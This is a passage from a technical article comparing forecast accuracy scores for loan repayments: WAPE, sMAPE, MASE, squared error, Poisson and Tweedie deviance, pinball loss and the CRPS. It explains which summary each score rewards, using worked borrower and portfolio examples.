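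A lender can do the same with cohorts, by averaging the score difference within each cohort and testing those averages. This handles the correlation within a cohort, but cohorts that live through the same recession are still correlated with each other. Averaging by calendar month accounts for the shared effect of a recession but leaves the correlation between one month and the next, which the test has to allow for. Either way, a lender with 12 cohorts has at most 12 independent observations, even with a million accounts.

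A significance test cannot correct a score that rewards the wrong forecast. When a borrower repays less than both methods predicted, the methods' APEs differ by the gap between the forecasts divided by the repayment, so the lower forecast always scores better. For a £50 repayment, a forecast of £639 beats one of £710 by 142 percentage points. With 100 independent three-outcome borrowers, a forecast 10% below the true mean would beat the true mean by about 4.6 standard errors, so the test would declare it significantly better.

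## Alternatives for a single-number forecast

The usual replacements for MAPE divide the error by something other than the individual repayment, or don't divide it at all. This stops small repayments from dominating the score, but most of the replacements still reward forecasting some summary other than the mean. The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts for the three-outcome borrower.

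| Score | £50 | £710 (the mean) | £1,000 (the median) | Best forecast | Zero repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | £660 | £348 | £290 | £1,000 | No problem |
| WAPE | 93% | 49% | 41% | £1,000 | No problem unless all are zero |
| Symmetric MAPE | 141% | 62% | 50% | £1,000 | 200% for any positive forecast |
| Root mean squared log ratio | 2.54 | 1.23 | 1.38 | £478 | Undefined |
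| Root mean squared error | £763 | £383 | £480 | £710 | No problem |
| Poisson score | £1,368 | £144 | £191 | £710 | No problem |
| Gamma score | 10.94 | 0.40 | 0.45 | £710 | Infinite |

*Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) points out that choosing the best method by a measure imposes that measure's properties on the forecasts. So, as with MAPE, it matters which summary of the distribution scores best, even if nobody trained a model on the score.

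### Absolute error and WAPE

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between forecast and actual in pounds. For forecasts f and repayments y,

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |fᵢ − yᵢ|

The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, by the same argument as for the APE but without the reweighting. The absolute error is twice the pinball loss for the 50% quantile. A repayment of zero needs no special treatment.

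An MAE of £50 is hard to judge without knowing how much borrowers usually repay. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) divides the total absolute error by the total repaid:

WAPE = Σ |fᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ yᵢ

*Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) explains that this ratio, also called the WAPE, is a weighted average of absolute percentage errors. Each account's weight is its share of all the money repaid, yᵢ / Σ yᵢ, so the yᵢ in the weight cancels the yᵢ that the APE divides by. In the earlier portfolio of 1,000 accounts, one borrower who repaid £1 against a forecast of £500 raised the MAPE from 10% to about 60%. If the other 999 repaid £500 each, the WAPE would be 10.1%.

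If six of ten borrowers repay £1,000, two repay £500 and two repay £50, the total repaid is £7,100. Forecasting the mean of £710 for each borrower gives absolute errors of 6 × £290 + 2 × £210 + 2 × £660 = £3,480, a weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) of 49%. Forecasting £1,000 for each gives 2 × £500 + 2 × £950 = £2,900, a WAPE of 41%. A lender that chose the forecast with the lower WAPE would expect £10,000 from these borrowers, 41% more than they repay.

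Kolassa and Schütz list unbiased choice between methods as an advantage of WAPE. WAPE does avoid MAPE's systematic preference for forecasts below the median, but it is unbiased only for the median. For a lender that needs the mean, WAPE rewards forecasts that are too high when the median is above the mean, as it is for this borrower, and forecasts that are too low when the median is below the mean.

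The second case can be severe, as with the sold debts that Thomas and colleagues studied, where 83% of borrowers repaid nothing. If all the debts are the same size and the lender can't tell the borrowers apart, forecasting zero for everyone gives a WAPE of 100%, while forecasting the true mean gives at least 166%. The non-payers contribute 83%, and the borrowers who repay more than the mean must contribute at least as much. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that WAPE and MAE can select a model that always predicts zero on data like these, and recommend squared errors instead.

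Some recent studies avoid a mismatch by applying WAPE to medians. Examples are *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the effects of interventions, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), which forecasts epidemics. This makes the comparison fair to every method, but it doesn't show a debt buyer which method has the best means.

Large accounts dominate WAPE. If 999 borrowers repay £500 each, exactly as forecast, and one business repays £500,000 against a forecast of £350,000, the WAPE is 15%. An accurate forecast of a large repayment can also hide errors on small accounts. If the lender had forecast the £500,000 exactly but been off by £250 on each of the others, the WAPE would be 25%, compared with 50% for the small accounts alone.

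This weighting suits a debt buyer, since a £150,000 error costs the same whether it comes from one account or 600. It suits a collections team less well, because the team decides account by account whom to call. Reporting WAPE separately for small and large accounts meets both users' needs.

### One ratio or an average of ratios

Analysts use WAPE to mean two different calculations. *FARE* (2026), a study of retail forecasting, divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all sales. With this version, MAE equals WAPE times the average actual value, so the two scores always rank methods the same way on the same data. Hewamalage and colleagues calculate WAPE for each series, then take the mean or median across series.

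Suppose a large cohort repays £1,000,000 with a total absolute error of £100,000, and a small one repays £10,000 with a total absolute error of £8,000. Their WAPEs are 10% and 80%, which average 45%, while the pooled ratio is £108,000 / £1,010,000, or 10.7%. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, recommends reporting both figures, since the average describes a typical series and the pooled ratio describes the total volume.

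In real data, a pooled ratio and an average of ratios can weight series very differently. *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms, 2024) uses a delivery company's orders from areas of London, where Westminster has about 5% of Romford's volume. A pooled ratio would give Romford about 20 times Westminster's weight, while an average of ratios would weight them equally.

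An average of ratios also has some of MAPE's bias, because it divides each cohort's error by the amount that cohort actually repaid. With one account per cohort, the average is exactly MAPE. The pooled ratio is much safer for small cohorts.

Analysts also need to say whether they measured errors on accounts or on totals. For 1,000 independent three-outcome borrowers, forecasting the mean gives a WAPE of 49% across accounts, but the typical error in the cohort's total is 1.4%.

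### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual:

sMAPE = (1/n) × Σ 2|fᵢ − yᵢ| / (fᵢ + yᵢ)

Symmetric MAPE gives the same score if the forecast and the actual repayment are swapped, so forecasting £100 for a £150 repayment and £150 for a £100 repayment both score 40%. But for a given repayment, it penalises a forecast that is too high less than one that is too low by the same amount, so Hewamalage and colleagues call it arguably less symmetric than MAPE.

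Defenders of sMAPE can answer that low forecasts sometimes do cost more than high ones, as when a shop runs out of stock and loses sales. A debt buyer has the opposite problem, because a forecast that is too high leads it to overpay. sMAPE also can't exceed 200%, which limits how much one account can affect the average.

When the borrower repays nothing, sMAPE is 200% for any positive forecast, whether £1 or £1,000. If the forecast and the repayment are both zero, the formula is undefined and the analyst has to choose a convention. If that case counts as no error, forecasting zero for all the sold debts would score 34%, while forecasting any positive amount for them would score at least 166%. The best forecast under sMAPE has no simple description such as the mean or median, which makes sMAPE a poor choice for repayments of any kind.

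### The log of the ratio

Tofallis proposes averaging the squares of ln(f / y), where f is the forecast and y is the actual repayment. This score penalizes a forecast of double the repayment as much as a forecast of half of it. In simulations with multiplicative errors, which grow in proportion to the amount, it was far better than MAPE at choosing the right model.

Tofallis also proves that fitting a model by least squares on this measure makes it predict the geometric mean. For the three-outcome borrower, that is

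1,000^0.6 × 500^0.2 × 50^0.2 ≈ £478,

a third less than the mean. So the score removes MAPE's bias relative to the geometric mean, but a lender that needs total cash would still have forecasts that are too low. If the analyst averages the absolute values of the logarithms instead of their squares, the best forecast becomes the median, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

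The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this score needs an adjustment for borrowers who repay nothing. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' predictions of how many students complete degree programmes with the actual numbers. The actual number was zero in 209 of the 608 cases, so the study adds one to both the predicted and actual numbers. If a lender does the same with repayment amounts, the score depends on whether the amounts are in pounds or pence.

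The log ratio suits amounts that are always well above zero, such as payment sizes among borrowers who pay, or the total for a large cohort. It also suits a lender whose question is about proportions. A lender that uses it to compare models should still correct the chosen model's forecasts to the mean before adding them up.

### Scaled errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by past errors instead of the outcome. The divisor is the MAE that a "naive" forecast, which repeats the last observed value, would have had on the account's earlier data:

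MASE = average |fₜ − yₜ| / average past |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced the mean absolute scaled error and called it the best available measure. It was the only measure that worked on all three of the paper's test series. A value below 1 means that the forecast's errors are smaller on average than the naive method's past errors.

Suppose a borrower paid £50, £0, £50, £50, £0 and £50 in the last six months. The month-to-month changes are £50, £50, £0, £50 and £50, which average £40. A forecast for next month that is off by £20 scores 20/40 = 0.5.

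The divisor in MASE, like the price paid for a debt, is known in advance and doesn't change which forecast is best, so the median forecast minimizes expected MASE, as it does expected MAE. Zeros in the period being forecast don't cause division by zero.

Mean absolute scaled error divides a forecast's error by the average past error of a naive forecast that repeats the last payment. A new loan has no repayment history, so this average can't be calculated. If a borrower has always paid £50 a month, or has never paid anything, the average is zero and the score is undefined. A nearly steady payer can also distort an average across loans, because the divisor is so small. If a borrower who pays £50 a month missed one payment in the middle of 60 months, the divisor is £100 / 59, or £1.69, and a £20 error scores almost 12.

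The divisor is also a problem at long horizons. It usually comes from naive forecasts one month ahead, but a debt buyer may be forecasting seven years ahead, so even a good model can be expected to score well above 1. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest using naive forecasts over the same horizon as the real ones, but admit that this is more complicated and harder to interpret. It also needs even more history.

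A related measure, the root mean squared scaled error, squares the errors in both the numerator and the denominator, so it can reward forecasting the mean. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses it to compare models at each level of aggregation, from detailed series to totals. For loans without a history, a lender can scale errors similarly by dividing each one by the balance owed, which is also known in advance.

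### Squared error

The mean squared error averages (f − y)², and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is its square root:

RMSE = √( (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The expected squared error of any forecast equals the variance of the repayment plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so forecasting the mean minimises it. For the three-outcome borrower, the variance is 146,400. Forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of √146,400, or £383, and forecasting £1,000 gives √(146,400 + 290²), or £480. Squared error also needs no adjustment for zero repayments.

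Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022) point out in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, that the RMSE and the mean squared error always rank models in the same order. That holds when the analyst takes one root, after averaging all the squared errors. If a lender scores one total for each cohort, takes the root of each cohort's squared error and averages the roots, each "RMSE" is an absolute error, and the average again favors forecasting the median.

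The main objection to squared error is that a few large errors can decide the result. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a dispute over the M-competition, an early comparison of forecasting methods. One researcher declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because its RMSE was lowest. Chatfield then found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

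*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which language models predicted sixteen economic indicators. Five were counts of jobs or homes, and these produced more than 99.99% of the summed squared error. The others were percentages or indices. Relative errors were instead unstable for monthly changes close to zero.

A lender's errors are all in money, so they are comparable, but squaring them gives large accounts much more influence than their share of the money. Suppose a portfolio has 10,000 three-outcome borrowers and one business loan that repays £500,000 against a forecast of £400,000. If the lender forecasts the mean for every borrower, the business loan accounts for about 87% of the total squared error but less than 7% of the money.

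One alternative is to score each account's repayment as a share of its balance. The best forecast is still the mean, and accounts of different sizes have a similar influence on the score. A second alternative is to keep the score in pounds but use one that grows more slowly with account size.

### Every score that rewards the mean

A scoring function is consistent for the mean if the mean always has the lowest expected score. Gneiting presents a theorem by Savage that identifies all such functions, under mild conditions. The penalty must never be negative, must be zero for a perfect forecast, and must change smoothly with the forecast. A function that meets these conditions is consistent for the mean if and only if it is a Bregman function, which has the form

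S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f),

where φ is a convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards, and φ′ is its slope. The penalty is the height of the curve at the actual repayment above the straight line that touches the curve at the forecast. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so the penalty is never negative.

The proof that the mean wins takes two steps. If the repayment has mean m, the expected penalty of a forecast f is E[φ(y)] − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (m − f), and the expected penalty of m itself is E[φ(y)] − φ(m). The difference between them is

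φ(m) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (m − f),

which is the penalty that f would receive if the repayment were exactly m. That can't be negative, so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean.

Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. Absolute error, APE, sMAPE and the squared log ratio don't have the Bregman form, so no adjustment to the data will make the mean the best forecast under them in general. Gneiting adds that squared error and its multiples are the only members of the Bregman family that depend only on the difference between forecast and actual.

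Two other members suit money better. With φ(y) = y ln y − y, the result is

Poisson score = y × ln(y / f) − y + f.

With φ(y) = −ln y, it is

gamma score = y / f − ln(y / f) − 1.

Statistical software usually reports twice these amounts and calls them the Poisson and gamma deviance. The scores differ mainly in how much they depend on the size of the amounts. Forecasting £100 for a £50 repayment and £1,000 for a £500 repayment gives squared errors of 2,500 and 250,000, Poisson scores of £15 and £153, and gamma scores of 0.19 in both cases. In the portfolio with the business loan, that loan contributes less than 1% of the total Poisson score.

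The Poisson score works for zero repayments, where the penalty equals the forecast. If the three-outcome borrower's £50 becomes zero, the new mean of £700 still has the lowest expected score, £180, compared with £231 for £1,000. A forecast of exactly zero has an infinite penalty if the borrower pays anything, but the mean is zero only when there is no chance of payment. The gamma score requires both the forecast and the repayment to be positive, so it works for cohort totals but not for accounts that may repay nothing.

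Insurers use a family that lies between the two. The Tweedie deviance has a power setting, which is 0 for squared error, 1 for Poisson and 2 for gamma. Settings between 1 and 2 correspond to a distribution with a lump of probability at exactly zero and a continuous range of positive amounts, much like repayment data. *A Latent-Space Statistical Learning Framework for Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2026) says that insurers frequently fix the power at 1.5, which often gives stable average predictions. The penalty is then

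4 × (√f − √y)² / √f,

which is finite when y is zero. *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) argues for the Tweedie deviance in rainfall forecasting, where most readings can be zero and a few are very large.

These scores are harder to explain than a percentage. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) accepts this objection but shows what MAPE can miss. It compares MAPE with a loss that accounts for the size of each area in three invented scenarios, which the two measures rank in opposite orders. In the first, every area has a percentage error of 2, and the loss is 11.08. In the second, errors are smaller everywhere except in the smallest area, and MAPE rises to 2.5 while the loss falls to 2.9. In the third, errors are generally smaller than in the first, but the largest area is much less accurate. MAPE improves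 slightly, to 1.97, while the loss rises to 18.19.

A lender can still report an easily understood percentage by measuring how much a model reduces the score compared with a simple benchmark. Fissler and colleagues do this for insurance claims by injured workers, where their best model had a gamma deviance about 31% lower than that of a forecast that was the same for every claim.

Scores in this family can still rank imperfect models differently. Fissler and colleagues varied the Tweedie power and found that a set of decision trees scored best over a wide range of powers, while a Poisson regression did well at powers near 1 and worse at higher ones. They recommend using the real cost of errors as the score if it is known, and otherwise choosing a score based on whether the data contain zeros and how much weight large amounts should have. For account-level repayments with many zeros, this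 advice suggests the Poisson score or a Tweedie power below 2. Squared error is a simpler option when the accounts are of similar size.

### Total forecast divided by total actual

The simplest check on a set of mean forecasts is

Σ fᵢ / Σ yᵢ,

which should be close to 100%. For a large group of three-outcome borrowers, forecasting the mean gives about 100%, forecasting £1,000 gives 141% and forecasting £50 gives 7%. A lender that reported this ratio next to WAPE would see at once that the forecast with the best WAPE was promising too much cash. *Automobile demand forecasting* follows a similar practice, reporting a separate measure of bias alongside its weighted percentage error.

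The ratio alone can't rank models. Fissler and colleagues fitted several models to three quarters of their 82,017 insurance claims and tested them on the rest. The percentages below come from the models' average errors.

| Model | Total forecast ÷ total actual | Gamma deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every claim | 99.8% | 5.04 |
| Regression on the log of the claim, converted back | 15% | 11.8 |
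| The same regression, multiplied by 6.64 | 100.8% | 3.83 |
| Decision trees, uncorrected | 84% | 3.54 |
| Decision trees, corrected | 100.7% | 3.50 |

The check caught the regression whose forecasts were far too low, an example of the error that can arise when converting logarithms back to money. But the ratio was closest to 100% for the model that gave every claim the same forecast, although that model contained no information about individual claims.

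Errors in opposite directions also cancel. If a lender forecasts £150,000 for one cohort and £50,000 for another, and each repays £100,000, the combined ratio is 100%. Fissler and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the check for different values of each input and of the forecast itself. A lender could do this by balance, age of debt and collection strategy, and for accounts with low, medium and high forecasts.

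Chance also affects the ratio. For 1,000 independent three-outcome borrowers, the total has a standard deviation of 1.7% of its mean, so a ratio of 110% would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high. If the borrowers share a good or bad economy, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation is about 13% of the mean, and an accurate forecast could easily produce a ratio of 110% in a bad year.

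## Pinball loss and the continuous ranked probability score

In a bad year, a lender whose mean forecast was accurate can still collect 13% less than it expected. A predictive distribution shows whether the lender allowed for such a year, which the mean alone does not, because it gives low totals a probability. Pinball loss scores one quantile of the distribution at a time, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores all the quantiles together. Both scores are in units of money and can be calculated when a borrower repays nothing.

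### Pinball loss

For a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, a forecast q and a repayment y,

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At quantile level 0.1, each pound the borrower repays above the forecast adds 10p to the pinball loss, and each pound of shortfall adds 90p. At level 0.5, both add 50p, so the loss is half the absolute error. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, use the loss to forecast the whole distribution of the unemployment rate. They picture it as a V that tilts as the level moves away from 0.5.

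The true quantile has the lowest expected loss. Let F(q) be the probability that the repayment is at most q. Raising the forecast by £1 adds 1 − τ to the loss whenever the repayment is below the forecast and subtracts τ whenever it is above. The expected loss therefore changes by

(1 − τ) × F(q) − τ × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

for each extra pound. The loss falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above it, so the best forecast is the point where F(q) reaches τ. That point is the τ-quantile.

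For the three-outcome borrower, F jumps from 0 to 0.2 at £50, to 0.4 at £500 and to 1 at £1,000. At level 0.1, the expected loss falls by 10p for each pound up to £50. It then rises by 10p a pound up to £500, by 30p a pound up to £1,000 and by 90p a pound after that. The best forecast is £50, which costs

0.1 × (0.6 × £950 + 0.2 × £450) = £66.

| Level | True quantile | Expected loss of the true quantile | Expected loss of the mean, £710 |
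|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £50 | £66 | £174 |
| 0.5 | £1,000 | £145 | £174 |
| 0.9 | £1,000 | £29 | £174 |

Forecasting the mean, £710, gives an expected pinball loss of £174 at every quantile level τ, because deviations from the mean average zero. Repayments exceed £710 by an average of 0.6 × £290 = £174, counting the other cases as zero, and fall short of it by an average of 0.2 × £210 + 0.2 × £660 = £174. Pinball loss weights these two amounts by τ and 1 − τ, which add up to 1, so the expected loss doesn't depend on τ. This holds for the mean of any distribution.

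### Choosing the level from costs

The level expresses how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose a lender plans its spending on a repayment forecast. If borrowers repay less, it has to borrow at short notice, which costs 9p for each missing pound. If they repay more, the extra cash sits idle, which costs 1p a pound. The right level is

cost of a surplus / (cost of a surplus + cost of a shortfall) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

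Planning on £50 from the three-outcome borrower would cost this lender an average of £6.60, compared with £17.40 for planning on the mean and £26.10 for planning on £1,000.

The lender has to apply the quantile level to the amount that determines its costs, which is usually total repayments. For 1,000 independent three-outcome borrowers, the 10% quantile of total repayments is about £694,500. The individual 10% quantiles add up to only £50,000, because adding them treats every borrower as having a bad outcome at once.

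Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the τ-quantile only if it measures errors as g(q) − g(y), for some non-decreasing function g, and gives them the same two weights as pinball loss. If g is the amount in pounds, the score is pinball loss itself. If g is the logarithm of that amount, the score measures proportional errors, but it is undefined when the repayment is zero.

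### From pinball loss to the CRPS

A lender with a whole distribution does not have to choose one level. The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1:

CRPS = 2 × ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of the τ-quantile) dτ

*Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021) credits this form to Laio and Tamea. The true quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss at every level, so the true distribution has the lowest expected CRPS.

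The three-outcome borrower's quantile is £50 for levels up to 0.2, £500 for levels between 0.2 and 0.4, and £1,000 above that. Integrating the expected pinball loss over these three ranges gives £13.20, £30.60 and £52.20. The total is £96, and the expected CRPS of the true distribution is twice that, £192.

If the forecast is a single number x, every quantile equals x. A repayment y above x then scores 2 × (y − x) × ∫τ dτ = y − x, because the integral of τ from 0 to 1 is 1/2. A repayment below x scores x − y in the same way. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so a lender can compare point forecasts and distributions on one scale.

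| Forecast | Score if £1,000 repaid | Score if £500 repaid | Score if £50 repaid | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | £98 | £198 | £468 | £192 |
| Distribution with a 6% chance of £50 | £45 | £250 | £646 | £206 |
| The median, £1,000, as a certainty | £0 | £500 | £950 | £290 |
| The mean, £710, as a certainty | £290 | £210 | £660 | £348 |

MAPE did not distinguish the second forecast from the true distribution in the earlier comparison, but their CRPS values differ by about £14 per borrower.

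Each score for a distribution comes from a second formula for the CRPS, which compares F with what happened at every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the repayment was at most z and 0 otherwise. If the borrower repays £500, the true distribution differs from this term by 0.2 at each threshold between £50 and £500, and by 0.6 at each threshold between £500 and £1,000. Squaring these differences and integrating over the thresholds gives a score of 0.04 × £450 + 0.36 × £500 = £198. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes the CRPS as the integral over all thresholds of the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability.

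A third formula is the most convenient for simulations:

CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average absolute error of the draws, which by itself favours overconfident forecasts. For the three-outcome borrower, it is £384 for the true distribution and £290 for a point forecast of £1,000. The second term corrects for the forecast's spread. It is £192 for the true distribution and zero for the point forecast, so subtracting it gives an expected CRPS of £192 for the true distribution and £290 for the point forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) proves that the expected CRPS of a true distribution is half the average absolute difference between two draws from it.

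If the second average includes each draw's zero difference from itself, the score is biased upward, especially with few draws. The expected score of K draws from the true distribution is then £192 × (1 + 1/K), so a simulation with nine passes would score £213 on average, and the same model with a thousand passes would score £192. Averaging only over pairs of different draws removes this bias. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses an unbiased estimator of this kind with ten draws per forecast.

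### When the CRPS hides a bad mean

A model can have a good CRPS but a mean that is useless for pricing. Suppose a borrower has a 90% chance of repaying nothing, a 9% chance of repaying £100 and a 1% chance of settling a large debt for £10,000. The mean is £109, and the true distribution has an expected CRPS of £107.01.

Model A overlooks the settlement and gives a 10% chance of £100, so its mean is £10, which is 91% too low. Model B has the right chance of a settlement but gives a 19% chance of £100, so its mean is £119, which is 9% too high. The expected CRPS is £108.00 for model A and £108.01 for model B. The CRPS squares the error in the probability, so model A's error of one percentage point adds little to its score even though it spans £9,900.

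A debt buyer that used model A would bid less than a tenth of what the debts were worth. The buyer should therefore also score the means by squared error or the Poisson score. Squared error clearly favours model B, but because so few borrowers settle, it would take about 2,000 accounts for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

### Turning the loss into a percentage

Analysts usually turn these scores into percentages by dividing by total repayments, as WAPE does. *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (2023), which describes a forecasting package, gives the weighted quantile loss for one level as

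2 × (sum of pinball losses) / (sum of actual repayments).

At level 0.5, twice the pinball loss is the absolute error, so dividing it by the mean repayment gives the WAPE of the median. For a large group of three-outcome borrowers, this is 2 × £145 / £710 = 41%, the WAPE found earlier for forecasts of £1,000. The same ratio is 19% at level 0.1 and 8% at level 0.9. The CRPS divided by the mean repayment is 27%.

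Software often averages the weighted loss over nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reports the result as the CRPS. *It's TIME* (2026) does this for its forecasting benchmark. For the three-outcome borrower, the nine-level average is £213 before scaling. This is 11% above the exact figure because the average leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, where the loss is small. The difference matters little if every method uses the same grid, but a lender should not compare a nine-level figure from one system with an exact CRPS from another.

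The choice of levels matters more for debts that few people repay. For the sold debts that Thomas and colleagues studied, the true quantiles at the first eight levels are all zero if the lender cannot tell the borrowers apart, so only the ninth level tests the model's predictions about payers. Adding levels such as 0.95 and 0.99 would test these predictions better.

Large accounts have more weight in the sum, as they do in WAPE, and *Chronos* (2024) warns of the same effect for series of different sizes. The effect is much smaller than with squared error. In the earlier portfolio with one business loan, that loan would contribute about 5% of the total CRPS, compared with 87% of the squared error.

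A lender that wants small accounts to count equally can scale each account's loss separately. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use the scaled quantile loss, which divides each series' pinball loss by the average past error of a seasonal naive forecast, the same divisor that MASE uses. They checked that this divisor was not close to zero in their data. For loan accounts it often would be, so a lender would do better to divide by the balance owed, as with squared error.

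### Why pinball-MAPE keeps the old faults

Another percentage version divides each pinball loss by that account's own repayment. Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, trained a neural network on this loss, which they call pinball-MAPE:

For a forecast q of the τ-quantile and an actual repayment y, the pinball loss, doubled and expressed as a percentage of y, is 200 × τ × (y − q) / y if y is at least q, and 200 × (1 − τ) × (q − y) / y if y is below q.

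At level 0.5, this is the ordinary absolute percentage error. The researchers adjust the level on held-back data to offset bias, and a level above 0.5 corrects forecasts that are too low. They tested the network on monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries, where the smallest average demand was 343 MWh a month. Demand like this never comes near zero, so dividing by it does little harm.

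The formula is still undefined when the repayment is zero, and small repayments dominate it. Gneiting's result on weighted scores implies that the best forecast is the τ-quantile of the distribution after reweighting by one over the repayment. The reweighted probabilities for the three-outcome borrower are 80%, 8% and 12%, so the best forecast is £50 at every level below 0.8, £500 between 0.8 and 0.88, and £1,000 above that.

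A single level also cannot correct the bias for all borrowers. If repayments are lognormal, the quantile of the reweighted distribution at level τ is exp(μ − σ² + σz), where z is the standard normal quantile at the same level. This equals the mean, exp(μ + σ²/2), only when z = 1.5σ. The lender would need a level of 0.67 for borrowers with σ = 0.3, 0.93 for those with σ = 1 and 0.99 for those with σ = 1.5. Using 0.93 for everyone would make the forecasts too high for the first group and too low for the third.

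### Checking calibration when repayments cluster

Pinball loss and the CRPS rank models, but they do not show directly whether the stated probabilities are right. The usual check is to calculate the share of repayments that fall at or below each predicted quantile, which should be 10% for the 10% quantile, and so on.

This check can reject a perfect forecast when many borrowers repay exactly the same amount, such as nothing or the full debt. For the three-outcome borrower, the true 10% quantile is £50, but 20% of repayments are at or below it. The true median is £1,000, but all repayments are at or below it.

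A correct check tests whether, for each level τ, the share of repayments strictly below the quantile is at most τ and the share at or below it is at least τ. These shares are 0% and 20% for the 10% quantile and 40% and 100% for the median, so both forecasts pass.

Alternatively, the analyst can convert each repayment into a random position in its predictive distribution. If the three-outcome borrower repays £50, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 0.2. For £500 the range is 0.2 to 0.4, and for £1,000 it is 0.4 to 1. Over many accounts, the numbers from a calibrated model spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the model that gives £50 a 6% chance, 20% of the numbers would fall below 0.06, which would be easy to see on a chart. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*, use a similar random draw to smooth their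 predictive distributions, including where several values coincide.

Lenders should also check the clusters at zero and full repayment. They can group borrowers by the predicted probability of paying nothing, compare that probability with the share in each group who paid nothing, and do the same for full repayment. The CRPS can't replace these checks because it barely penalises small shifts in where a model places probability. If a model spreads the probability of a zero repayment evenly between £0 and £10, the CRPS hardly changes, but a collector can no longer tell from the forecast how likely a borrower is to pay anything.

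A calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers are certain to repay £1,000 and the other half are certain to repay nothing. A model that gives every borrower a 50% chance of each outcome is perfectly calibrated but has a CRPS of £250 per borrower. A model that tells the two groups apart has a CRPS of zero.

### Scoring the distribution of a portfolio's losses

Scores for individual accounts do not show whether a model allows for borrowers defaulting together. In the earlier example of 1,000 borrowers in a good or bad economy, a model that ignores the economy can give every borrower exactly the right distribution, so its CRPS per account is the best possible £192. But it predicts a total within a few tens of thousands of pounds of £710,000, while the actual total is usually close to £805,000 or £615,000. Its expected CRPS for the total is about £88,000, compared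 with about £51,000 for a model that includes the economy.

Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, scored forecasts of portfolio totals using 538,942 American mortgages from Freddie Mac, of which 35,923 defaulted. The simplest of their five models is linear and treats defaults as independent after accounting for each loan's characteristics and the economic data. The "spatial" models add a hidden risk level for each area, and the "spatio-temporal" models let that risk change from year to year. Both types come in a linear version and a version built from decision trees.

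For every year from 2008 to 2022, the researchers trained each model on earlier years and simulated the next year's losses 100,000 times. They counted the whole unpaid balance of a defaulted loan as lost, so the figures are losses before any recoveries. The table shows the scores in millions of dollars.

| Model | CRPS | 99% quantile loss | Root mean squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, independent | 269.9 | 115.8 | 426.9 |
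| Linear, spatial | 262.7 | 121.0 | 417.8 |
| Linear, spatio-temporal | 312.8 | 118.8 | 561.5 |
| Trees, spatial | 203.4 | 107.2 | 382.3 |
| Trees, spatio-temporal | 259.8 | 102.1 | 496.0 |

The spatial tree model had the best CRPS and squared error, and the spatio-temporal tree model had the best 99% quantile loss. The linear spatial model was second on squared error and last on quantile loss. A bank that provisions for the mean loss could reasonably choose a different model from a bank that sets capital for extreme losses.

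The pandemic is probably part of the reason. Defaults jumped in 2020, and the spatio-temporal models, which carry recent risk forward, then greatly overestimated losses for 2021. Squared error penalizes a large overestimate heavily, whereas the 99% quantile loss increases by only one cent for each dollar by which the quantile was too high.

The quantile results rest on very little evidence, because the test covers only 15 years and losses should exceed a correct 99% quantile in only one year out of 100. Overestimates alone could produce a score of $102 million only if the predicted quantile exceeded the actual loss by about $10 billion on average. A few years in which losses exceeded the quantile therefore probably account for most of the score, and another crisis could easily change the ranking.

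The researchers also checked the default probabilities of individual loans by sorting the predictions into 20 groups and measuring the gap between predicted and observed default rates. The average gap ranged from 0.90 percentage points for the spatial tree model to 1.34 for the linear spatio-temporal model, which is large given that only about 1.6% of the yearly loan records ended in default. The spatio-temporal tree model ranked loans by risk best, but its average gap was 1.07 points, so good ranking did not guarantee accurate probabilities.

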